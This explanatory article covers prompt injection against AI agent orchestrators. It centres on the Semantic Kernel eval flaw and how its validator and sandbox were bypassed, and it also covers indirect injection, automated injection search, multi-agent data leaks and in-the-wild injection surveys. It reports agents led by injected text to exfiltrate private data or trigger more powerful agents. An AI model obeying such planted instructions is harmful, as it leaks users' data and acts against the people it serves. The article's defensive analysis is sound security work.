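# Prompt Injection in AI Agent Orchestrators Such as Microsoft Semantic Kernel, and How It Is Mitigated

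## How an agent orchestrator turns text into actions

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. An agent orchestrator, or agent framework, is software that lets the model act by using tools, which are functions in ordinary code that might search a database, send an email or run a script. The orchestrator sends the model a prompt with descriptions of the available tools, runs whichever tools the model's reply names, and returns the results to the model as more text. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for C#, Python and Java, is a well-known example. LangChain and CrewAI are others.

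Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a plain chatbot, the harm is mostly limited to a bad answer. In an agent, the model may instead produce a tool call (structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments), which the orchestrator normally runs. In 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, since fixed, that could let injected text cause remote code execution, where an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. No known method makes models immune to prompt injection, so developers also add defences to the orchestrator, its host machine and the network services around it.

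### Semantic Kernel, AutoGen and their successor

Semantic Kernel's public repository dates from March 2023. Microsoft also built AutoGen, a framework for applications in which several agents work together. In October 2025 it released a preview of Microsoft Agent Framework to replace both. Shawn Henry, Microsoft's product lead for all three, told developers to think of the new framework as "Semantic Kernel v2.0". Semantic Kernel and AutoGen went into maintenance mode, so they get bug fixes, security patches and stability updates but no new features, according to a Microsoft statement that VentureBeat quoted.

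Agent Framework reached version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, according to the software vendor Atlan, whose overview from the end of August still lists AutoGen as in maintenance. Henry had promised support for Semantic Kernel for at least a year after the 1.0 release. If Microsoft keeps that promise, teams that still run Semantic Kernel can expect security patches until at least April 2027.

### One request, step by step

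The kernel in Semantic Kernel is an object in the developer's program that holds a set of plugins, which are groups of functions, and the connection to a model. Developers mark the functions the model may call, using an attribute in C# or a decorator in Python, and Semantic Kernel hides the rest from the model. For each marked function, it generates a description in JSON, a text format for structured data. The description contains the function's name, an optional sentence on its purpose, and a schema that lists the parameters, their types and which ones the model must supply.

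Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* uses a pizza-ordering plugin as its example. The plugin's add-to-cart function takes a size from a list of three, toppings from another list, a quantity and a free-text field for special instructions. The schema omits the shopping cart number because an internal service fills it in. Microsoft recommends leaving out such parameters to save tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and advises against free-text parameters because the model may fill them ambiguously. Both practices also improve security, because an injected instruction cannot set a cart number that is not a parameter, and it can do far less with a choice of three sizes than with an open text field.

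To demonstrate one of the flaws, Microsoft's researchers built a small hotel-finder agent with a function named search_hotels, which takes a city as input. When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the program adds the sentence to the chat history under the user role. The history also contains any standing instructions from the developer, under the system role. Semantic Kernel sends this history and the description of search_hotels to the model.

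The model replies with a tool call that names the function search_hotels and sets the argument city to "Paris". So far the model has only produced text in a format that Semantic Kernel recognises. Semantic Kernel then extracts the name and the argument, converts the argument to the type the function expects, records the call in the history and runs the function. The hotel agent's function selects the stored records for Paris and then ranks them by vector similarity, a numerical measure of closeness in meaning.

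Semantic Kernel adds the result to the history as a new message under the tool role, then sends the whole history back to the model. This time the model returns an ordinary message listing a few hotels. Since that message contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the answer. Another tool call would have started another round, up to the maximum number of rounds that the framework sets.

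No person looked at the call before it ran. Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes* lists automatic invocation as the default. Developers have to switch on the manual mode, in which Semantic Kernel passes the list of chosen functions to their own code, which can refuse some of them.

### Who wrote the text the model reads

When the orchestrator calls the model a second time, the request about Paris is only part of the context, which is everything the model reads in one pass. The context now includes text from several authors, some of whom may be unknown to both the developer and the user.

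| Text in the context | In the hotel example | Who else may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer's standing directions | An insider, or anyone whose text a prompt template inserts |
| Tool descriptions | The name and parameter of search_hotels | The publisher of a third-party plugin |
| User message | "Find hotels in Paris" | An attacker who uses the agent, or a website from which the user copied text |
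| Earlier history | Previous requests and results | The authors of any page, email or document in it |
| Tool result | The hotel records | Hotel owners, reviewers, or anyone who can edit the database |
| Error message | A report of a failed search | An outside service on which the tool depends |

In Microsoft's demonstration, the researchers filled the hotel database themselves. A real travel site would take descriptions from hotels and reviews from guests, so the tool result would be the easiest place for an outsider to leave text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this kind of attacker a malicious content provider, who never needs to use the agent. The survey treats user input, outside content and tool output as untrusted, which in practice covers most of what an agent reads.

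The tool call also belongs on the list, although the model writes it. Its arguments depend on everything in the context, by design. In Microsoft's *Planning*, a user asks an agent to toggle all the lights in a room. The model first calls a function that lists the lights, then uses the result to see which are on and write the next calls. This task requires tool results to affect later calls, so a developer cannot simply remove that dependence.

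### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022, when Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 was instructed to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such instructions. Willison argued that this was a security exploit, and that it arose because developers building products on GPT-3 joined their own instructions and a stranger's input into one string.

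In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. Within days of Willison's post, people on Twitter were using it for fun on a recruitment company's bot that replied to any mention of remote work.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker does not need access to an application, but plants instructions in content that it is likely to retrieve while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications of their own. The instructions could be on a web page, in a code repository or in an email. On a page open in Microsoft's Edge browser, they affected the Bing sidebar even when a human visitor could not see them. They also counted cases where a user copies text from an attacker's site and pastes it into a chatbot, though these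 fall between direct and indirect injection because an innocent user enters the text.

Indirect prompt injection matters more for agents than direct injection because an attacker who leaves text in a hotel review can use the access of every user whose agent reads it. Typing into an agent directly often gives an attacker only what that user account could already reach, although a shared service with powerful tools is an exception.

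### One sequence, no enforced boundary

A processor or a database can keep instructions and data apart because it handles them through different mechanisms. A language model reads both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, and every earlier token can affect the prediction. Semantic Kernel can build prompts from templates, with the program inserting values at run time. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that the line between the developer's words and the inserted value then exists only in the text, so the model has to infer which parts carry authority.

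Special markers divide a chat model's token sequence into system, user, assistant and tool roles. Developers train the model to give the system role more authority than the user and to treat tool output as information only. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and their effect depends on what the model learned about them in training.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely a model's internal activity follows the role labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained simple classifiers to tell from that activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights. With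 the correct markers, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text. In another test, on one model, the classifiers rated text written in the style of a user but placed inside tool markers as 88% user and 9% tool output.

The style of a passage can affect how a model treats it more than its role label does, at least in models whose internals researchers can inspect. Delimiters and role labels are still useful engineering practices, but they are not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

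A stricter separation is hard even to specify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists it as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. One difficulty is that users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds. Someone who asks a coding agent to install a project expects it to follow the project's setup notes, which a rule against all instructions in retrieved files would prevent. The system has to recognise each new instruction and judge whether this user would want the agent to carry it out for this task.

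### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form field, the program joins it with other strings to build a query, and the database runs the fragment. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the query and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

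Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection in his first post and hoped for a similar fix, a model that would accept instructions in one parameter and data in another. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that injection through the input field still worked. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the original post calling parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

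In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads experienced web developers. He accepts that data can act as an instruction in both. For example, if a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, hidden text in the CV can direct the model to approve the candidate. But the comparison suggests a remedy like parameterised queries, which rely on a database engine's distinction between commands and values. A model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof about all possible ones, but the failure of the early attempt at separate fields supports it.

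He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends that designers assume an attacker can reach every tool the model can call, then limit what those tools can do with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

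The analogy with SQL injection holds again once the tool call has left the model. A search function that puts the city into a database query can use a parameterised query, which fully prevents SQL injection through that value.

### A bad call and a badly handled call

The term "prompt injection" is often used for two different failures. In one, the model makes a bad decision. For example, if the travel agent also has an email tool, a hotel review could lead the model to send the user's itinerary to a stranger. The orchestrator may have done nothing wrong, because the function exists, the arguments have the right types, and the email tool works as its developer intended.

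The review could lead the model to put an odd string in the city argument. If search_hotels runs that string as program code, as the default filter in Microsoft's hotel agent could, it contains a sink, which is an operation that becomes dangerous when an attacker controls its input. This flaw is in conventional software, so a patch can remove it even if the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

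Microsoft's researchers attribute both of the Semantic Kernel flaws they describe to the software and say the model behaved as designed. That seems fair for those flaws, but a fully patched orchestrator would still send the itinerary. The researchers advise developers to treat any tool parameter that the model can influence as if the attacker had written it, whether or not the orchestrator has such flaws.

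### How to read an advisory

A defect in an orchestrator normally leads to an advisory, a published notice of the flaw and its fix. Each flaw gets a CVE number so that different databases can identify it the same way. The hotel agent's flaw is CVE-2026-26030. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists it as affecting all releases of the Python version of Semantic Kernel before 1.39.4. Semantic Kernel for .NET has separate version numbers. For anyone who cannot upgrade at once, the entry suggests keeping the affected component, an in-memory data store, out of production systems.

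CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using a formula that combines a string of ratings called the vector. This flaw's ratings are close to the worst possible. An attacker can exploit it over the network with little difficulty and an ordinary user's privileges, no victim has to click on anything, and the effects can spread beyond the vulnerable component. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) shows a score of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the Croatian national listing, shows 9.9 for an identical vector, which matches the formula's result. Because listings can differ slightly like this, it is useful to read the vector as well as the score.

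According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, Microsoft released the corrected version on 10 February 2026, nine days before the advisory appeared. An operator checking for past break-ins has to cover the time from the day they deployed a vulnerable version to the day they installed the fix, regardless of the advisory's date.

The brief official description of CVE-2026-26030 doesn't mention prompts or language models. It also omits two conditions for an attack, which Microsoft's researchers gave in their own post. The attacker needs some way to influence what the agent reads, and the agent's search plugin has to use the in-memory store with its default settings. An operator needs only the version number to decide whether to upgrade, but has to work out whose text the agent was reading to judge whether an outsider could have used the flaw before then.

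## How injected text redirects tool calls

Some attacks, like the one that sends the travel agent's itinerary to a stranger, don't require a flaw in the software. Every tool works as its developer intended, and the injected text changes only the purpose of the call.

### Three things an injection can change

Suppose an assistant has one tool that reads the user's mail, one that searches the user's private files and one that sends messages. Each morning the user asks it to summarise the new mail and answer simple questions about meetings. One day an attacker sends the user an email with an ordinary question about Thursday, followed by instructions for the assistant.

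In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) name three parts of an agent's work that injected text can affect: the choice of tool, the values of the arguments and the interpretation of earlier results. In the mail example, a summary requires only the mail tool, but after reading the attacker's message, the model may also call the file search. The orchestrator runs this call because the user is allowed to search those files and the call has the correct format.

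The model may also pick the right tool but fill in the wrong values. If the user asked for replies, a call to the messaging tool is normal, but the attacker's text could change the recipient or lead the model to paste a paragraph from a private file into the body. If the developer logs only tool names, the log won't show either change.

Finally, the injection can affect how the model uses the result of one tool call in the next. For example, the file search correctly returns a salary spreadsheet, which is added to the context. If the attacker has described the spreadsheet as the attachment that the meeting organiser needs, the model may put its contents in the next message. A complete theft usually needs all three changes: an unnecessary search, a misused result and a message to the wrong address.

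Injected text can cause a leak by changing only the arguments of a tool call. Dong and colleagues gave models a customer profile with four fields (age, gender, income bracket and occupation) and asked for a tool call to prepare a product offer. The prompt contained a privacy policy. It also contained a memo, standing in for the attacker's text, that presented the four fields as required for an official purpose such as compliance. The researchers tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models with 24 calls each. Protected data appeared in 20.8% of calls from the configuration that leaked least often and 75% of calls from the one that leaked most often. Calls that leaked data contained an average of 3.25 of the four fields.

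Stricter policies reduced the number of calls containing protected data, from 20 of 30 under the weakest of four policies to 8 of 30 under the strictest. All eight came from the Claude configurations. The test was small and used invented profiles, and the researchers only recorded the calls that the models proposed, so no data was sent. They also put the policy, the profile and the memo into a single labelled string, so it is unclear how much separate roles would have helped. In these tests, a written policy lowered the rate of leaks but did not reliably prevent them, even though the model called the right tool for the task.

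### The lethal trifecta

The mail assistant is dangerous because of what its tools can do together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three capabilities that let an attacker steal data from any agent that has them all:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The assistant's file search gives it access to private data, and its messaging tool lets it send data out. Its mailbox holds private correspondence and also exposes the assistant to untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

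Removing any one of the three stops the theft. If the assistant read no mail from outsiders, the attacker could not give it instructions. If it had no private data, there would be nothing to steal, and if it had no way to send anything out, the data could not reach the attacker. The trifecta only covers theft, though. An assistant with no outbound channel could still delete files or give its user a false summary.

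Willison points out that a tool can leak data by making any web request, including one that loads an image, or by showing a link for the user to click. Removing the messaging tool would therefore not prevent leaks if the assistant's summaries could display images from the web.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment with built-in agents. As Willison recounts, the researchers hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a developer guide. Google's Gemini model read the page and collected credentials and code from the user's workspace. It then used a second agent with a web browser to send them to a malicious site, so the attack needed no email or messaging tool.

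A single product can supply all three capabilities. The code-hosting site GitHub offers its tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. In an attack that researchers reported in 2025, an agent using GitHub's server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could then look up information in private repositories and publish that information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code.

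Willison lists products with this kind of weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the path by which data could leave, but the model remained open to manipulation. People who combine tools from several suppliers have no vendor to make such fixes for them, so Willison advises them to avoid that combination of capabilities altogether. The later Agents Rule of Two turns similar advice into a design rule.

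### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

The trifecta shows which agents an attacker could exploit, but not how often an attempt succeeds. Researchers often measure the success rate with AgentDojo, a framework that simulates a bank, a travel booking service, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. The agent's tools read and change the simulation's state, which records any email sent or payment made.

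AgentDojo contains more than 900 tests, each of which combines a user task with an injected task. For example, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May, and the attacker wants the agent to email a stranger. AgentDojo places the attacker's text where outside content would naturally appear, in this case inside the calendar entry. After the run, ordinary code rather than a language model checks whether the agent sent the email, so an agent that only promises to send it does not count as compromised.

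The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent carries out the injected task. Utility is the share of user tasks that it completes, with or without an attack in progress. Researchers measure both because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. They also use both to judge defences, which can lower the attack success rate but also reduce utility.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which simple injections worked about one time in four against an agent based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. That figure is now outdated, and it does not form a trend with AgentDojo's results because the two benchmarks use different tests.

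Most early tests used injections that people wrote by hand. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, let software search for better ones. They adapted two methods:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs access to the model's internal weights. It surrounds the attacker's request with 30 extra tokens and keeps replacing them to make the model more likely to agree.
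- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) only needs to send text to the agent and see the response. One language model writes candidate injections, another scores the agent's reaction, and the program keeps the best candidates and asks for variations.

Each method was used to make injections for one known task and "universal" ones meant to work whatever the user had asked. The experiments covered 80 combinations of user task and injected task. Each search was run four times, and each resulting injection was tested six times. The targets included Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, and GPT-5.

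| Method | Attack success rate, Qwen3-4B | Attack success rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, one known task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| GCG, one known task | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |

The researchers had no access to GPT-5's weights, so its GCG scores come from injections they had developed on smaller models. Such injections rarely worked on another company's model. They also succeeded less than 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the universal ones reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker targeting a leading model therefore does much better if they can test injections on it while developing them.

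The 4.7% success rate is an average over many attempts. Universal TAP succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in four attempts on 30% of the 80 combinations. Someone attacking the mail assistant can send more than one email, so the 30% figure may be closer to the actual risk. However, universal TAP never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel setting, which Hofer and colleagues had left out while developing the injections.

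The success rate also depends on the attacker's model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the universal injections instead of GPT-5, their success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. An agent's measured resistance could therefore fall without any change to the agent, as attackers gain access to better models. Success also varies by setting. On Qwen3-4B, an unoptimised command worked about a quarter of the time in Slack but almost never in the office workspace, the setting closest to the mail assistant.

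A model can have a low attack success rate because it follows instructions poorly in general. GCG injections succeeded less often against Gemma3-4B, another small model, than against Qwen3-4B, but Gemma3-4B also completed fewer ordinary tasks. The researchers suspect that it sometimes failed to follow the attacker's instructions for the same reason it failed to follow the user's.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them at the frontier, so their scores do not give the odds that an attack will succeed against an agent running today. Even for these models, the scores are lower limits on vulnerability, because they come from particular attacks and a better one might have succeeded more often.

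### When one agent redirects another

The three parts of the trifecta do not have to belong to the same agent. In many companies, a central agent splits a request into tasks and delegates them to specialist agents. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single injection could spread through such a system. They call the central agent the orchestrator, but "coordinating agent" is clearer here because it is a language model, not the framework that runs the tools.

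The system had a coordinating agent, an SQL agent that answered questions from a staff database, and a notification agent that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The SQL agent could read the private table only when a privileged user was using the system. For anyone else, it could not even detect that the table existed. An attacker without privileges therefore could not get the private data by typing instructions into the system.

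The attacker instead leaves an injection in the public table, in the field for a department's name. Later, a privileged user asks an innocent question, such as which department Mark works in. The SQL agent, running with that user's access, reads the injected text, retrieves the social security numbers, and returns them to the coordinating agent with a request to send them to an outside address. The coordinating agent passes this on to the notification agent, which sends the email. Every access check works correctly because the user has permission, but the SQL agent has become a confused deputy, using that permission on the attacker's behalf.

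Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, with and without knowledge of the database's layout. They ran 3,000 tests on each of five models and counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. In the table, the number of queries is the number of tests divided by the number of successes, and each range covers three database sizes.

| Model | Queries per successful theft, layout known | Queries per successful theft, layout unknown |
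|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

These figures also come from 2025 models and are most useful for comparing designs. Neither keeping the database's layout secret nor using a larger database gave much protection. However, an alert user might have noticed the attacks, because GPT-4.1 answered only about 62% to 78% of users' questions correctly with an injection in the database, compared with at least 92% without one.

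Claude Sonnet 4's clean record did not extend to a system without the notification agent, in which the attacker wanted the private data copied into the public table. Against attacks that used no knowledge of the database layout, it failed about once in 78 queries on the smallest database and about once in 450 or 500 on the larger ones. The SQL agent resisted all of those attacks when it worked alone, with no coordinating agent, so a safety test of a single agent did not predict how the same model would behave in a group. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses, though they call this only a hypothesis.

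When Claude Sonnet 4 coordinated specialist agents running GPT-4.1 mini, thefts succeeded once every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker SQL agent paraphrased the attacker's instruction before passing it on, which hid its purpose, so the stronger model did not object. A careful coordinating model therefore gives limited protection if it sees only other agents' summaries of what they have read.

Naik and colleagues calculate that even an attack that succeeds once in 500 queries could leak the data within five days at a company with 100 people, assuming about one query per person per day. In their design, those queries must also come from privileged users and reach the poisoned record, so the leak might take longer at a real company.

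### The Google ADK repository

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), published by Pillar Security on 3 August, describes a similar path between agents in that repository, through which an outsider could use one agent to start another with more power.

The weaker agent sorted incoming pull requests. It ran whenever an outsider submitted one, and it could read, label and comment on them. Only project members could use the stronger agent, which they started by posting a comment that began with a certain name. GitHub checked who had written the comment, but the sorting agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account that Google had made a collaborator. If an injection in a pull request led the sorting agent to post that comment, the check would accept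 it as coming from a trusted person.

Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the setup. The model ignored his first attempts but complied once he presented the comment as a normal step in the sorting process. The stronger agent then started and followed the instructions in the comment. It had access to shell commands, which its developers had apparently not intended, and through them to a GitHub access token. An attacker could use the token to edit other people's comments and approve changes in the name of an automated reviewer, though not to change the code directly. This could make a malicious pull request look as if the project had already checked it.

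Google paid no reward for the report because a human maintainer would still have had to merge the change, though it credited Lisichkin and tightened the repository's security. Shortly after the first discovery, the project had added two new automated jobs with the same weakness. An agent that read issues from any outsider could post the command that started a second agent, which wrote code. The second agent also had a faulty filter on the commands it could run, a separate software flaw that could have exposed credentials for Google's cloud services. The affected jobs were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed the fix on 21 July. It also told Lisichkin that code went through an internal review before reaching its codebase.

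Pillar claims this is the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The weakness and the agents were real, but Lisichkin carried out the attack in his own copy of the system. The case shows that a check on who sent a command loses its value when an agent that reads strangers' text can send commands from a trusted account.

### Injections found in the wild

Researchers carried out the attacks on Antigravity, the staff database and the ADK agents as demonstrations. Readers could take the title of OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, to mean that criminals were behind the ADK case. Two groups have searched the public web for injections to find out what people outside research are doing.

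In a study published in 2026, Google looked for prompt injections in pages from Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of such attacks, used Gemini to filter out the many pages that only discuss prompt injection, and checked the remaining results by hand. They found pranks, instructions meant to improve AI summaries, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and text meant to drive away AI crawlers. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but these were crude, and some looked like site owners' experiments. The researchers saw no large-scale use of the more advanced methods that security experts had published in 2025.

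Google reported that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the underlying counts, and with few cases to start from, the rise could mean only a modest number of new pages. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or roughly one in 124,000, in about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025. Two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Almost 8,900 were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, and about 3,100 to detect bots. Only 13 were meant to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the system's instructions.

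Most of the people who wrote the injections meant them for machines to read. Around 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as page headers and code comments. Many were also old, since about two-thirds of the archived pages had already contained an injection a year earlier.

Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and checked all 5,200 results by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 cases, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, because removing the page's code also removed the signs that the text had been hidden. In six cases, a model identified the injection but still followed it. None of the models had tools, so the test covers only the first step of an attack on an agent.

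Neither study covered the places where a targeted attack is most likely. The archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and the operator of a malicious site can show an injection only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else. Private mailboxes and company databases are not on the public web. Lisichkin sent Google a log of injection attempts that other people had made in the ADK repository, which gives limited evidence of more targeted activity. At least one attempt came from another researcher, who got the sorting agent to print a harmless marker.

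## When a tool argument becomes executable code

The attacks in the previous section misused tools that worked as intended. Microsoft's hotel agent had a worse problem, a flaw in the Python version of Semantic Kernel (CVE-2026-26030). An attacker could put code where the agent expected a city name, and the framework would run it. This is code injection, in which software mixes outside input into code and executes the result.

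### From a city name to a line of Python

The hotel agent keeps its records in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which needs no external database. Microsoft describes it as useful for prototypes and for work that needs very fast access.

The flaw was in how the store selected records for the requested city. A filter for Paris only has to check whether each record's city field equals "Paris". Semantic Kernel's default filter instead wrote a line of Python as text, with the model's value between two quotation marks, and passed it to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. The line defined a lambda expression, a small function without a name, which the store applied to every record.

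This works for "Paris". But Python uses quotation marks to tell where a piece of text begins and ends, and the default filter did not check the value for them. A quotation mark in the value could end the text early, and Python would then treat the rest of the value as code. SQL injection exploits the same mistake in database queries.

In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that lambda expressions would replace an older kind of Semantic Kernel filter, in which the developer passed the field's name and the wanted value to a method as two separate arguments. Microsoft called the new filters "type-safe". That is reasonable for a lambda that a developer types into an editor, because the editor can check it. But the default search filter assembled its lambda as text while the program was running, so an editor could not check it.

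Most of the default filter function dates from 19 June 2025, according to the source code history, so the flaw was probably in released versions for about eight months. However, MITRE lists every release before 1.39.4 as affected, so releases from before that date may also be vulnerable.

### Who could exploit the flaw

According to the researchers, an attack through a prompt required influence over the agent's inputs and a search plugin that used the in-memory store with its default settings. Developers can replace the default filter function with their own, and an agent whose developer had written a plain comparison would not have had this vulnerability.

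Microsoft (2026) describes another route in its security listing. An attacker sends a malicious filter string to an application that accepts filters from users over the network, perhaps as advanced search options. This attack doesn't require a language model, so a team that has ruled out prompt injection could still be exposed if its program passes users' filters straight to the store.

According to one answer in the listing, any authenticated attacker could trigger the flaw, but according to another, the attacker does not need to sign in. In practice, whether an attacker needs an account depends on whether the application requires users to log in.

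The flaw also makes direct prompt injection much more serious. Someone typing into the travel agent could go beyond their own account and run code with all the permissions of the agent's process, which might include access to passwords for other services and every other user's data.

### Three safeguards that failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated the danger of eval and added a validator to check each filter before eval ran it. The validator converted the filter into a syntax tree, in which every node stands for one element of the code, such as a name, a comparison or a function call. It checked the form of the expression and looked for forbidden names. If the filter passed, Semantic Kernel ran it in a restricted environment.

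The check on form accepted only lambda expressions, which kept out import statements and class definitions. But a lambda can contain almost any expression, including function calls. The attacker's code went inside the lambda that the default filter had already opened, so the finished line was still a lambda expression.

The validator checked names against a blocklist of identifiers that could lead to code execution, such as functions that open files or run other code. Microsoft's researchers reached the operating system's command shell using four names missing from the list. They also noticed that the validator examined only two kinds of node, so it would have missed a forbidden name written in another form. Their attack did not need this second gap.

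The restricted environment removed Python's built-in functions to limit what code could do if it got past the validator. This took away the usual names for dangerous operations, but the researchers' code could still reach those operations through links between objects. Every value in Python is an object with a link to its type, and types have links to other types. The code followed these links to a part of Python that loads modules, and used it to reach the command shell.

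The blocklist therefore had to be complete for the other safeguards to matter, and it was not.

### The four parts of the fix

The researchers describe a four-part fix, which includes an allowlist of node types. The validator now accepts only comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literal values and similar safe constructs. Previously it examined only two kinds of node, so it could miss constructs that the developers hadn't considered, which it now rejects.

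Some filters legitimately need to call functions, so the validator also has an allowlist of functions. The researchers' attack needed calls to load a module and start a command. Even if injected code reached a dangerous function today, the allowlist should block the call.

Another part is still a blocklist, which bans the special attributes that lead from a value to its type and on through Python's class hierarchy. The researchers' code used that path to get around the removal of the built-in functions.

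The last part restricts the bare names in a filter to the lambda's own parameter, which stands for the record the store is checking. Injected code can no longer begin by naming a module, a type or a function such as eval.

The four parts overlap on purpose. The researchers' attack needed both function calls and links between types, so the rule against either one would probably have stopped it. A future attack would have to get past all four parts.

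### Why the allowlist works better

Even when developers write them with equal care, a blocklist and an allowlist fail differently. If a dangerous name is missing from the blocklist, an attacker gains a way in, perhaps without anyone else noticing. Leaving a harmless operation off the allowlist breaks someone's search, and that person reports a bug.

A blocklist is also harder to write than an allowlist. Python offers many ways to perform the same operation, an application's libraries may add more, and developers would have to predict all of them. To write an allowlist, developers only need to know what the filter is for. A hotel search, for example, needs little more than comparing a field with a value.

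An allowlist still depends on its entries, and the release history suggests that this caused trouble in Semantic Kernel. According to NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic" of the in-memory store, which probably means the change from a blocklist to an allowlist. The site's notes for version 1.39.3 list no change to the filter. According to GitLab's listing of the advisory, the change in version 1.39.4 blocks dangerous attribute names. The security company Miggo, which analysed the patch, also found a new blocklist of attributes.

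If that reading is right, the allowlist came two releases before the official fix and was not enough alone, probably because a filter has to read an attribute to find a record's city. Permitting attributes in general also permits the ones that lead to a value's type, so the team had to ban those by name. A stricter design would permit only the fields that the developer has declared for the records, which would also block any dangerous attribute missing from the current blocklist.

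For operators the consequence is simple. Versions 1.39.2 and 1.39.3 may already contain part of the protection, but MITRE counts both as vulnerable.

Later source code contains a more basic fix that the researchers' four-part description does not mention. Before the default filter inserts the city, Python now converts it to a properly quoted value, so a quotation mark in the city's name remains part of the name. This fixes the original vulnerability in the hotel agent and makes the validator a second defence. An application that accepts whole filter strings from its users still depends on the validator, because those strings are themselves code.

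### Dates, scores and signs of use

Microsoft released the fix almost three months before its researchers explained the attack in public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| 10 February | Microsoft releases version 1.39.4 |
| 19 February | GitHub publishes the CVE record |
| 10 March | Microsoft adds the flaw to its own security listing |
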